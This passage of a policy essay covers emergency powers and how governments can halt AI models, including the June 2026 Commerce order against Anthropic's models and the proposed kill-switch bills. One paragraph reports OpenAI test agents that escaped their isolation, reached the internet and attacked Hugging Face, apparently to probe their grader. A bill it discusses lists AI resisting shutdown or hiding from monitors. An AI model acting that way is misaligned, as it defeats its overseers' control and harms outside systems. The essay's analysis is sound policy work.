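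The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president does not sign. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president. In that case, one house had overturned a decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a former foreign student, stay in the country. After the ruling, Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

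Ending an emergency over the president's objection therefore takes two-thirds of each house. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border to pay for a wall after Congress refused most of the money. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Joe Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency the following month. A US president can keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 of the 100 senators, whereas 151 of South Korea's 300 legislators can end martial law over their president's objection.

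Most American emergency declarations rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. To use it, the president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes mostly from abroad, and declare an emergency. The president may then block, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents have used the act mainly for sanctions. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* begins with Jimmy Carter's November 1979 order freezing Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Later presidents have kept that order in force.

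About fifty national emergencies are now in force in the United States. The Preamble gives 48, and other recent counts run from 43 to 51. They include the emergency that George W. Bush declared three days after September 11, 2001, which Trump renewed in September 2026, the 25th renewal in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). An act meant to end four outdated emergencies has allowed about twelve times as many, but the total exaggerates the change because most of the current emergencies freeze the assets of particular foreigners and hardly affect anyone else.

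### The ruling on emergency tariffs

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use the 1977 act to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over drug smuggling and the trade deficit, and imposed the tariffs to deal with both. They were at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner and reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power under the act to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that the act never mentions tariffs or duties. The same phrase in the act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would make part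 of the act unconstitutional.

Roberts went further in a part of the opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. The three would require clear authorization from Congress before a president claims a power of such economic importance, even in an emergency. Roberts repeated Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." Three other justices reached the same result by interpreting the statute in the ordinary way, so a majority did not adopt the broader rule.

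The decision limits what a president can do after declaring an emergency, but it does not make declaring one harder. The government argued that courts may not review the declaration itself, and the Court did not decide that question. The remedy was also slow. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying until February 2026.

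Other tariff statutes show how Congress could have written the 1977 act. One lets the president impose a surcharge on imports of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days. These limits restrict the president without requiring a court to judge whether an emergency exists.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman's rule of rising majorities, which would have hampered Papen in 1932, works in stages that he called a "supermajoritarian escalator." After a major terrorist attack the president could act alone for a week or two, long enough for Congress to meet. Continuing the emergency would then take a vote of Congress:

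| Period | Vote needed to continue | Senators needed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First one or two weeks | None | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 51 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 60 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 80 |

Under the proposed scheme, 21 senators could end an emergency after roughly half a year by voting against its renewal. Under the National Emergencies Act, ending one takes 67 senators if the president objects. Emergencies expire by default under both schemes, but the Act lets the president renew one alone. Anyone drafting a new emergency statute, for AI or anything else, has to decide who can renew an emergency.

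Ackerman expected the rising threshold to influence a president from the start, because a president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to avoid abuses and share information. Ackerman would also give the opposition a majority of seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and require the government to compensate innocent people it detained. He took the basic idea of a rising threshold from South Africa, whose constitution allows an emergency to last 21 days without a vote. Parliament can then extend it for up to three months by a simple majority, but each later extension needs 60 percent.

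The legal scholar David Cole objected to Ackerman's proposal to let the government, in the meantime, detain people for several weeks on much weaker evidence than usual. Cole thought this would repeat the mistake of late 2001, when officials jailed hundreds of foreigners who turned out to have no connection with terrorism. The compensation would only partly address this objection.

France offers a rough test of the voting rule. After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, the National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6. It voted again in May 2016, about when Ackerman would require 80 percent. Only about 70 percent voted in favor, 46 to 20 in a nearly empty chamber, so under his rule the emergency would have ended unless the government had found more supporters. But after the attack in Nice two months later, the deputies voted 489 to 26 for another extension.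 The rule might have ended the emergency during a quiet period, but it would not have stopped parliament from restoring it after a new attack.

The French government finally let the emergency lapse in November 2017, after parliament had passed an ordinary counterterrorism law containing milder versions of several emergency powers. Ackerman's scheme would allow the same thing, because a legislature without the 80 percent vote needed to renew an emergency could still pass a permanent statute by a simple majority. A constitution could prevent this by protecting certain rights from ordinary legislation, but an act of Congress could not, since a later Congress can always change it.

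### Gross on normalization

Laws like the French one are what Gross means by normalization. In *Chaos and Rules*, he argues that each kind of separation between emergencies and normal life tends to break down.

Time limits on emergency powers fail when governments keep finding reasons to extend them. Israel has been in a declared state of emergency since May 1948. Powers limited to one region also spread when officials elsewhere want them. In 1988 the British government let courts in Northern Ireland hold a suspect's silence against him, and in 1994 Parliament extended much the same rule to England and Wales, for ordinary crimes as well as terrorism.

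Measures that apply only to dangerous outsiders are easier to accept, but they can spread too. Bush's order of November 2001 on military detention covered only non-citizens. The following June he had the military hold José Padilla, an American citizen whom federal agents had arrested in Chicago. Similarly, police given a power to fight terrorism will find it convenient against drug dealers, and may come to think they need it.

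Gross also describes how one emergency affects the next. Once people are used to a measure, they see it as the baseline rather than an exception. A government facing a new threat will then want something stronger, because the old measure is already in use and evidently did not prevent it. Judges who have upheld the earlier step find the next one harder to reject. Each step can look small even if the total change, which nobody ever votes on, is large.

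### Posner and Vermeule's reply

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, American law professors who favour strong executive power, called this a ratchet theory and attacked it in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They argue that the theory's supporters have not explained why emergency powers should only grow, as a ratchet turns only one way. Officials may get used to a power, but courts, voters and opposition parties have reasons to take it back when the danger passes. Americans have much more liberty now than in 1800, whereas they would have less if every war had permanently reduced it. The Supreme Court greatly strengthened the protection of free speech in the decades after the speech prosecutions of the First World War.

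They add that a lasting change need not be bad. A government may learn in a crisis that its old rules were too restrictive, and keep a useful power for that reason. Critics who call the result a ratchet have to show both that the new rule survived and that it is worse than the old one.

This is a strong argument against the claim that emergencies steadily destroy freedom in general, but a weaker one against Gross's point that particular powers outlast the reasons for them. A country can protect speech better than it did in 1918 and still keep a surveillance law or a sanctions list that nobody would adopt today. The Northern Irish and French examples show that this happens, but they do not show how often, because scholars who look for normalization tend to collect cases in which it occurred. A fair test would start with a complete list of emergency measures and count how many survived.

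In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule went on to argue that law restrains modern presidents very little and that politics restrains them much more. They point out that the 1970s statutes meant to control the president, including the two emergency acts, have mostly failed. They think fears of an American dictatorship are exaggerated, both because a president still needs public support, allies in Congress and a chance of re-election, and because democracies as rich as the United States have hardly ever collapsed.

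The legal scholar Richard Pildes replied in *Law and the President* (2012) that law and politics are hard to separate. Voters and officials care whether a president is acting legally, so a court ruling or a clear statute can make an act more or less politically damaging. South Korea is better evidence for Pildes than for either extreme. The crowds and reluctant soldiers support the claim that politics matters most, but they rallied around a vote that the constitution made binding. The tariff ruling is harder for Posner and Vermeule to explain, because two of Trump's appointees helped strike down his main economic policy while his party controlled both houses of Congress.

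### Studies of many countries

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt examined whether these provisions help governments cope with natural disasters. They scored constitutions on how easily the executive can declare an emergency and how much extra power it gains, and compared deaths in disasters of similar severity.

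Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in disasters, although emergency powers are meant to save lives. Basic human rights also suffered more after a disaster where declaring an emergency was easy. They think the most plausible explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

The result is surprising enough to treat with caution. Countries with powerful executives may also have worse hospitals, weaker buildings or more corrupt officials, and statistical controls only partly account for these differences. Deaths and severity are hard to measure in poor countries, and a written constitution may not reflect what a government does in practice. The study undermines the assumption that more emergency power means better protection, but it cannot show that a particular country would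 save lives by amending its constitution. It also does not cover wars or terrorist attacks, in which speed and secrecy may matter more.

Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline while a state of emergency was in force. This increase is relative, so if a democracy would otherwise have a 4 percent chance of starting to decline in a given year, an emergency would raise the chance to 7 percent, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm.

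Lührmann and Rooney could not assign emergencies at random. Wars, coups and economic collapse lead governments to declare emergencies and also damage democracy directly. A leader who already plans to weaken parliament may declare an emergency as one of several steps, and banning the declaration would then only change the method. Yoon's case fits this pattern if the prosecutors are right about the drones. The 75 percent figure is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as an estimate of the effect of emergency law itself.

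Both studies compare countries by their formal rules and declarations, so neither can test Gross's alternative, in which officials break the law openly and then ask the public to forgive them. Nobody keeps a comparable record of such cases, and there may be too few for a useful count.

### Can emergency powers do good?

In *Emergency Powers for Good* (2024), Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos argue that scholars concentrate on the abuse of emergency powers and overlook governments that use them to solve serious problems, including ones that ordinary politics has failed to solve.

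The European Union's response to the invasion of Ukraine is a good example for those who favor legalizing emergency powers in advance. In March 2022, about a week after the invasion began, EU ministers activated a temporary protection law that the EU had adopted in 2001 but never used. It gave Ukrainians the right to live and work anywhere in the EU without an individual asylum decision, and more than four million people have benefited. The ordinary asylum system could not have processed so many claims, and member states had argued for years about how to reform it.

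A power that can be used for good purposes can also be used for bad ones. Biden tried to use an emergency statute to cancel about $430 billion in student debt, and the Supreme Court stopped him in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). His lawyers had argued that courts should read emergency laws broadly because these laws are meant to let the government respond to the unforeseen. Roberts noted in the tariff case that Trump's lawyers made almost the same argument. Many people who welcomed one of these policies detested the other, and a rule that let judges uphold only the good ones would require them to decide policy.

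In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2026) complains that presidents too often try to turn these powers into "blank checks." He and the legal scholar Joshua Braver want Congress to set short expiry dates, require its own approval for extensions, and provide for closer judicial review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). These limits would allow most of what Chachko and Linos defend, because a government with a popular and useful measure should be able to win a vote on it within a few months, as the EU's ministers did at the start.

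Even the Ukrainian measure has outlasted its time limit. The 2001 law allows one year of protection, an automatic extension of up to a year, and another of up to a year if ministers vote for it. Most readers would have understood that as three years at most. The ministers decided that they could repeat the last step, and have extended protection to March 2027, five years after it began. The refugees still need it, but the ministers reinterpreted a limit they had set themselves.

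## The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several departments sixty days to design a voluntary framework under which developers of the most capable models could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Nothing in the order's section on the framework authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

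An article in Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system through the order alone, because he would have needed an existing or new statute. Ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department used an existing statute to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models.

### From release to return

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. The same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organizations for defending computer systems.

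At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced civil and criminal penalties for doing so without one (News Times, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Axios reported a 90-minute deadline, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

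Lutnick cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports the fullest public explanation, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

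Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the weakness was narrow and exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that recalling every model with such a weakness would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had proposed such a power two days before the letter arrived.

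After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in his June 26 letter that the talks had "yielded significant progress," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejected harmless requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also said its tests confirmed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.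 Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these claims, but the Commerce Department published no finding that contradicted them.

### How an export rule stopped a domestic product

Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad, and it did not forbid any American to use Fable. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation needs.

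The department had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those letters usually concerned particular customers. This one covered every foreign national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls its breadth unprecedented. Because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, the export ban in effect banned the product for everyone.

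This is accommodation in Gross's sense, because the department stretched existing law to cover the order. The Supreme Court did the same for Minnesota in *Blaisdell*, but here the executive interpreted the law in its own favor. Gross also warned that measures aimed at outsiders tend to spread to citizens, and this one did so within one evening.

### Was the order lawful?

The best case for the order begins with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which clearly lets the department control technology that matters to national security. A section cited in the letter provides for interim controls on emerging technology. A model's weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. They are plainly technology, and giving them to a foreign employee is probably an export.

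Rozenshtein, a law professor who calls the legal framework "facially plausible," describes a bolder argument that a model's answer might itself be an export if it tells a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool. The argument relies on the regulations' definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the department would also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreigners can extract the model's capabilities this way, access looks more like a transfer of technology.

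The government also had a defensible policy reason to act. An article in Lawfare accepts that export controls "could be justifiable" for such a model, since a hostile user who got past its safeguards might use it to attack banks or infrastructure.

The order's legality is in considerable doubt. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, the rule Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. He applied it to everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, so a Canadian student in Ohio, for example, lost access. The letter also targeted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous answers.

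The larger problem is whether using a model is an export. A user types a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

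The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for the model weights, but a control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's employees and left Fable online. To take Fable offline, the department had to rely on the weakest part of its interpretation. Four months earlier, in the tariff case, the Supreme Court had refused to read "regulate" broadly in another statute, and it might have been equally unwilling to read "export" broadly. But courts often defer to the executive on national security. At least one company sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

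### A licensing system without a licensing law

On June 26, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted these partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch it broadly.

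No statute or order required OpenAI to wait. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024, and says the company complied under protest. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take its main competitor's best model off the market in an evening.

Critics on both the left and the right concluded that the voluntary programme was no longer voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto involuntary licensing regime as soon as news of the GPT-5.6 limits appeared. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued the same at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that no single step created a licensing regime. But he argues that the steps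 together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when it can be released to the public.

Conner also says that the June directive starkly contradicted the executive order signed ten days before. That is fair as a description of the policy, because the administration had promised not to require permission and then required it. But the directive did not legally contradict the order, because the order's disclaimer covers only the section on the voluntary framework, and another clause preserves the powers departments already had.

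Under a strict licensing system, a company that releases a product without approval breaks the law, but OpenAI would not have broken the law by releasing without approval. Two releases in one month are also weak evidence of a system. The framework could show whether developers are free to refuse, but the administration, which finalized it around August 1, did not publish it. Conner (2026) returned to the subject in Lawfare in October, asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

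The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the administration for information on September 1. It asked for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies, according to Joe Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

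Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the letter of October 30 in which the government withheld all 60 pages that officials had found. They included the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access. The only record of legal authority the government listed was a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld. It cited national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential advice. Some of this is reasonable, since a list of organizations with early access could be useful to spies, but it is harder to see why the public may not know whether a programme is compulsory.

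### Comparing the order with earlier cases

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. No judge saw the evidence before the department issued the order, although a system like Dershowitz's warrants would have required it. Congress did not vote afterwards to approve or condemn the order, but some members wrote to the department on June 18 to ask about what the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called "a significant new application of export control authorities."

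The known evidence for the order was a report from one company about another company's product. Officials may have had more evidence, but they did not publish it, and they had no agreed threshold for how serious a weakness must be to justify government action. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" for this reason, which is too strong, because a demonstrated weakness in a powerful model is a reason to act, even if it proves to be a poor one.

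Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out a worse motive, retaliation. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. None of this proves retaliation, but outsiders could have tested the suspicion if the government had published a finding.

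Lutnick did not announce the order or admit to exceeding his powers. The public learned of it from Anthropic and could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on June 16. Even Daschner, in Frankfurt, put his order on file and took responsibility for it. Gross's model cannot apply to an official who claims to have followed the law, because such an official admits no violation that could be forgiven.

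No one in the government visibly risked anything either. A court that ruled against the department would probably have cancelled the order without penalizing Lutnick. Anthropic lost the use of its best models for nearly three weeks, and customers who had built products on them got no notice or hearing. The law firm Spencer Fane observes that the letter lifting the controls contains nothing for those customers.

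In the same letter, the department reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, and it set no criteria for doing so. No court has endorsed the department's reading of the law, so it is not quite the judicially approved precedent that Justice Jackson called a "loaded weapon". But the department has used this reading successfully once, and a later secretary can use it again without first defending it to a judge.

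Lutnick imposed the order "until further notice," with no expiry date. It ended when he and Anthropic reached a private agreement, which *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a "fragile truce." A company that needs its product back will promise a lot, and some of Anthropic's promises concern future models that had nothing to do with the reported weakness. However, Perez praises the way access returned in stages as evidence about the repair came in. Few existing rules for stopping AI systems provide for that.

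### What the order achieved, and how quickly

The government removed one of the world's most capable AI models from public use three days after its release and within hours of sending a letter. Nineteen days later, the model returned with a repaired safeguard. Congress took 22 months to legislate on Lincoln's arrests, and it has not yet passed any of the bills on dangerous AI proposed since June.

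The value of that speed depends on whose account of the weakness is correct. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. If Sacks was right that some of them could have turned it into a cyberweapon, even a week's delay for hearings would have been dangerous. If Anthropic was right, anyone who wanted to exploit those flaws could have used another model, and the shutdown prevented very little. The published evidence favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, and officials had to decide before most of it existed.

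The shutdown also weakened security. Organizations that used Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems lost access to it for at least two weeks. Some of these organizations were in allied countries. Rozenshtein noted that export controls could even keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the repair.

Urgency can explain why Lutnick did not go to a judge or Congress first. But he also published no reasons the next morning, and no court or committee reviewed the evidence during the following two weeks. Urgency does not explain these omissions, because neither step would have kept Fable online any longer.

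The order worked so quickly because Anthropic obeyed it and could switch the models off, since the weights were on servers it controlled. Tech Policy Press notes that such models normally stay on American servers while foreign customers use them over the internet. This is the main reason to doubt that their use is an export. If Anthropic had published the weights for anyone to download, the department would have had a stronger argument that technology was crossing the border, but it could not have recalled the copies.

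## Proposed legal powers to halt dangerous AI

On July 21, 2026, three weeks after Fable returned, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. According to Perez's account of the later investigations, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board of their own. They then reached the open internet, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Outside investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that graded them worked.

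Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, an official with the power to shut down any AI model in the country would not have known which one to stop.

Two days after the disclosure, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Other members introduced the FRONTIER Act that month, although it grew out of a draft from June. More proposals followed in the autumn, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. The proposals differ mainly in whether someone outside the executive branch checks the evidence before or after a model goes offline.

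### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Anthropic confirmed a Politico report that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model's release or use. The model would have to pose an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The draft would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model.

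Much of the evidence would come from outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to report it. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that this period starts when the evaluator finishes the assessment, which may be well after the first sign of danger.

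Like Dershowitz's torture warrant, this procedure has a judge rule on a single case before the government acts. The usual weakness of warrants is that the judge depends on the applicant's evidence, as in the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

Unlike the target of a wiretap, an AI developer would normally know about the application and could send lawyers and engineers to oppose it. But the developer holds the model, the test results and the records of what users did, and it pays the evaluator. A surveillance judge has to worry that the government is exaggerating the danger, but a judge in an AI case would have more reason to worry that the developer was understating it and that the government could not prove it.

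The reported threshold also leaves out probability, as did Dershowitz's proposal for torture warrants. If a model has a one in ten thousand chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the threshold. A judge could still reasonably say that nothing is imminent. Another judge might reason from the million deaths and suspend the model on very thin evidence.

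### A threshold written by a developer

Anthropic would be one of the main companies subject to this law. A spokesperson called the law's policies "sensible" and said they matched the company's published framework for advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given fuller reasons in a June essay, which Wheatley (2026) reported on in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems*. Amodei compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted mandatory outside audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and he wanted governments to have the legal authority to block any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

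The October draft is narrower than the essay. The triggers that reporters described omit one of the four kinds of risk Amodei named, the ability to speed up automated research in dangerous fields. The standard also changed from "unacceptable" to "imminent." A model that gives a terrorist group useful help with a weapon that will take two years to build could pose an unacceptable risk that is not imminent.

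Critics called the draft autocratic and said it let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts, according to Tech Times UK. The accusation is partly unfair, because Anthropic did not invent the numbers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses almost the same ones, and so did the FRONTIER Act in July. However, Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and that law uses the numbers only to define the risks that a company must plan for and report on. In Anthropic's draft, they determine when the government may step in, so a model likely to kill 40 people and do little other damage could stay on the market.

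A month before Anthropic's draft became public, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation and Consumer Reports urged the Senate to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The coalition also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further than Congress. Anthropic's draft includes the audits but would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

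### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill written by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would put the shutdown first and the court afterwards. It has two main parts. The first would require large developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year.

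The second part gives the secretary of homeland security emergency authority. After consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, the secretary may order a company to act, up to and including a shutdown, on determining that a "covered incident has occurred." Covered incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
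- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force while the secretary decides, and defying it can cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. If the June order had followed this timetable, the company could have waited a week for the secretary's answer, and Fable might have been back online before a court ruled.

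In California's recommendations of November 18, 2026, the shutdown also comes before court review. Both proposals resemble a declared emergency, in which the executive itself decides that the conditions exist and then acts.

The conditions in the Kill Switch Act are too strict because the secretary must wait for an incident. A weakness like the one Amazon reported in Fable would not qualify until it had led to one. The conditions are also too loose, because the definition of lost control is broad enough to include minor events. If a hospital's AI agent rescheduled patients against its instructions, a secretary could argue that it had pursued an unintended goal in a "high-stakes context," even if nobody was hurt.

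The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. It applies only to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing," and red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. The government could reasonably argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet, but it should not have to litigate that point during an emergency.

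### What would end a shutdown

Emergency powers tend to outlast the events that led to them, and the Kill Switch Act has little protection against this. An order under it has no expiry date, and its legal basis, that an incident "has occurred," will always remain true. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which gives the company an argument for lifting it once the danger has passed. But the bill's deadlines for objecting run out after 48 hours and 60 days, and it sets up no procedure for asking to have the order lifted after that.

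The bill also requires the secretary to update the definitions of the covered companies and technology within 90 days and then every year. The secretary could use these updates to extend the power from a handful of developers to hundreds of companies without another vote in Congress. The secretary would have to report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and requires no vote on it. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws.

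The bill improves on the June order in other respects. It would require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating data and, as far as practicable, to tell its customers what was happening.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, handles duration better. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes the version they introduced in July, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the secretary renews it with a fresh finding. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it when they are met or the risk has passed.

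The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, and then go to the federal district court in Washington. If the orders ran one after another, keeping a model offline for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals (45 + 4 × 90 = 405 days). The same secretary would make the findings for each order, whereas Bruce Ackerman would require the legislature to vote by increasingly large majorities. A determined secretary could keep renewing the order, as presidents do with national emergencies, but would have to defend the claim of a present danger each time.

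*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts help with a cyberweapon towards catastrophic risk only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available." Anthropic argued in June that other public models could find the same flaws, and that claim, if true, could have defeated the order under this bill. The secretary may also restrict a model's development or its use inside the company, so the power could apply to an unreleased model like the one in OpenAI's test. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under the Kill Switch Act.

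| | Who orders the halt | Trigger | Court review | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent threat to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | Before the halt | None reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | An incident that has already occurred | After the halt | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The secretary of commerce | Imminent risk to 50 or more people, or of at least $1 billion in damage | After the halt | 45 days, then 90, renewable |
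| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" | After the halt | None |

### Licensing and the European powers

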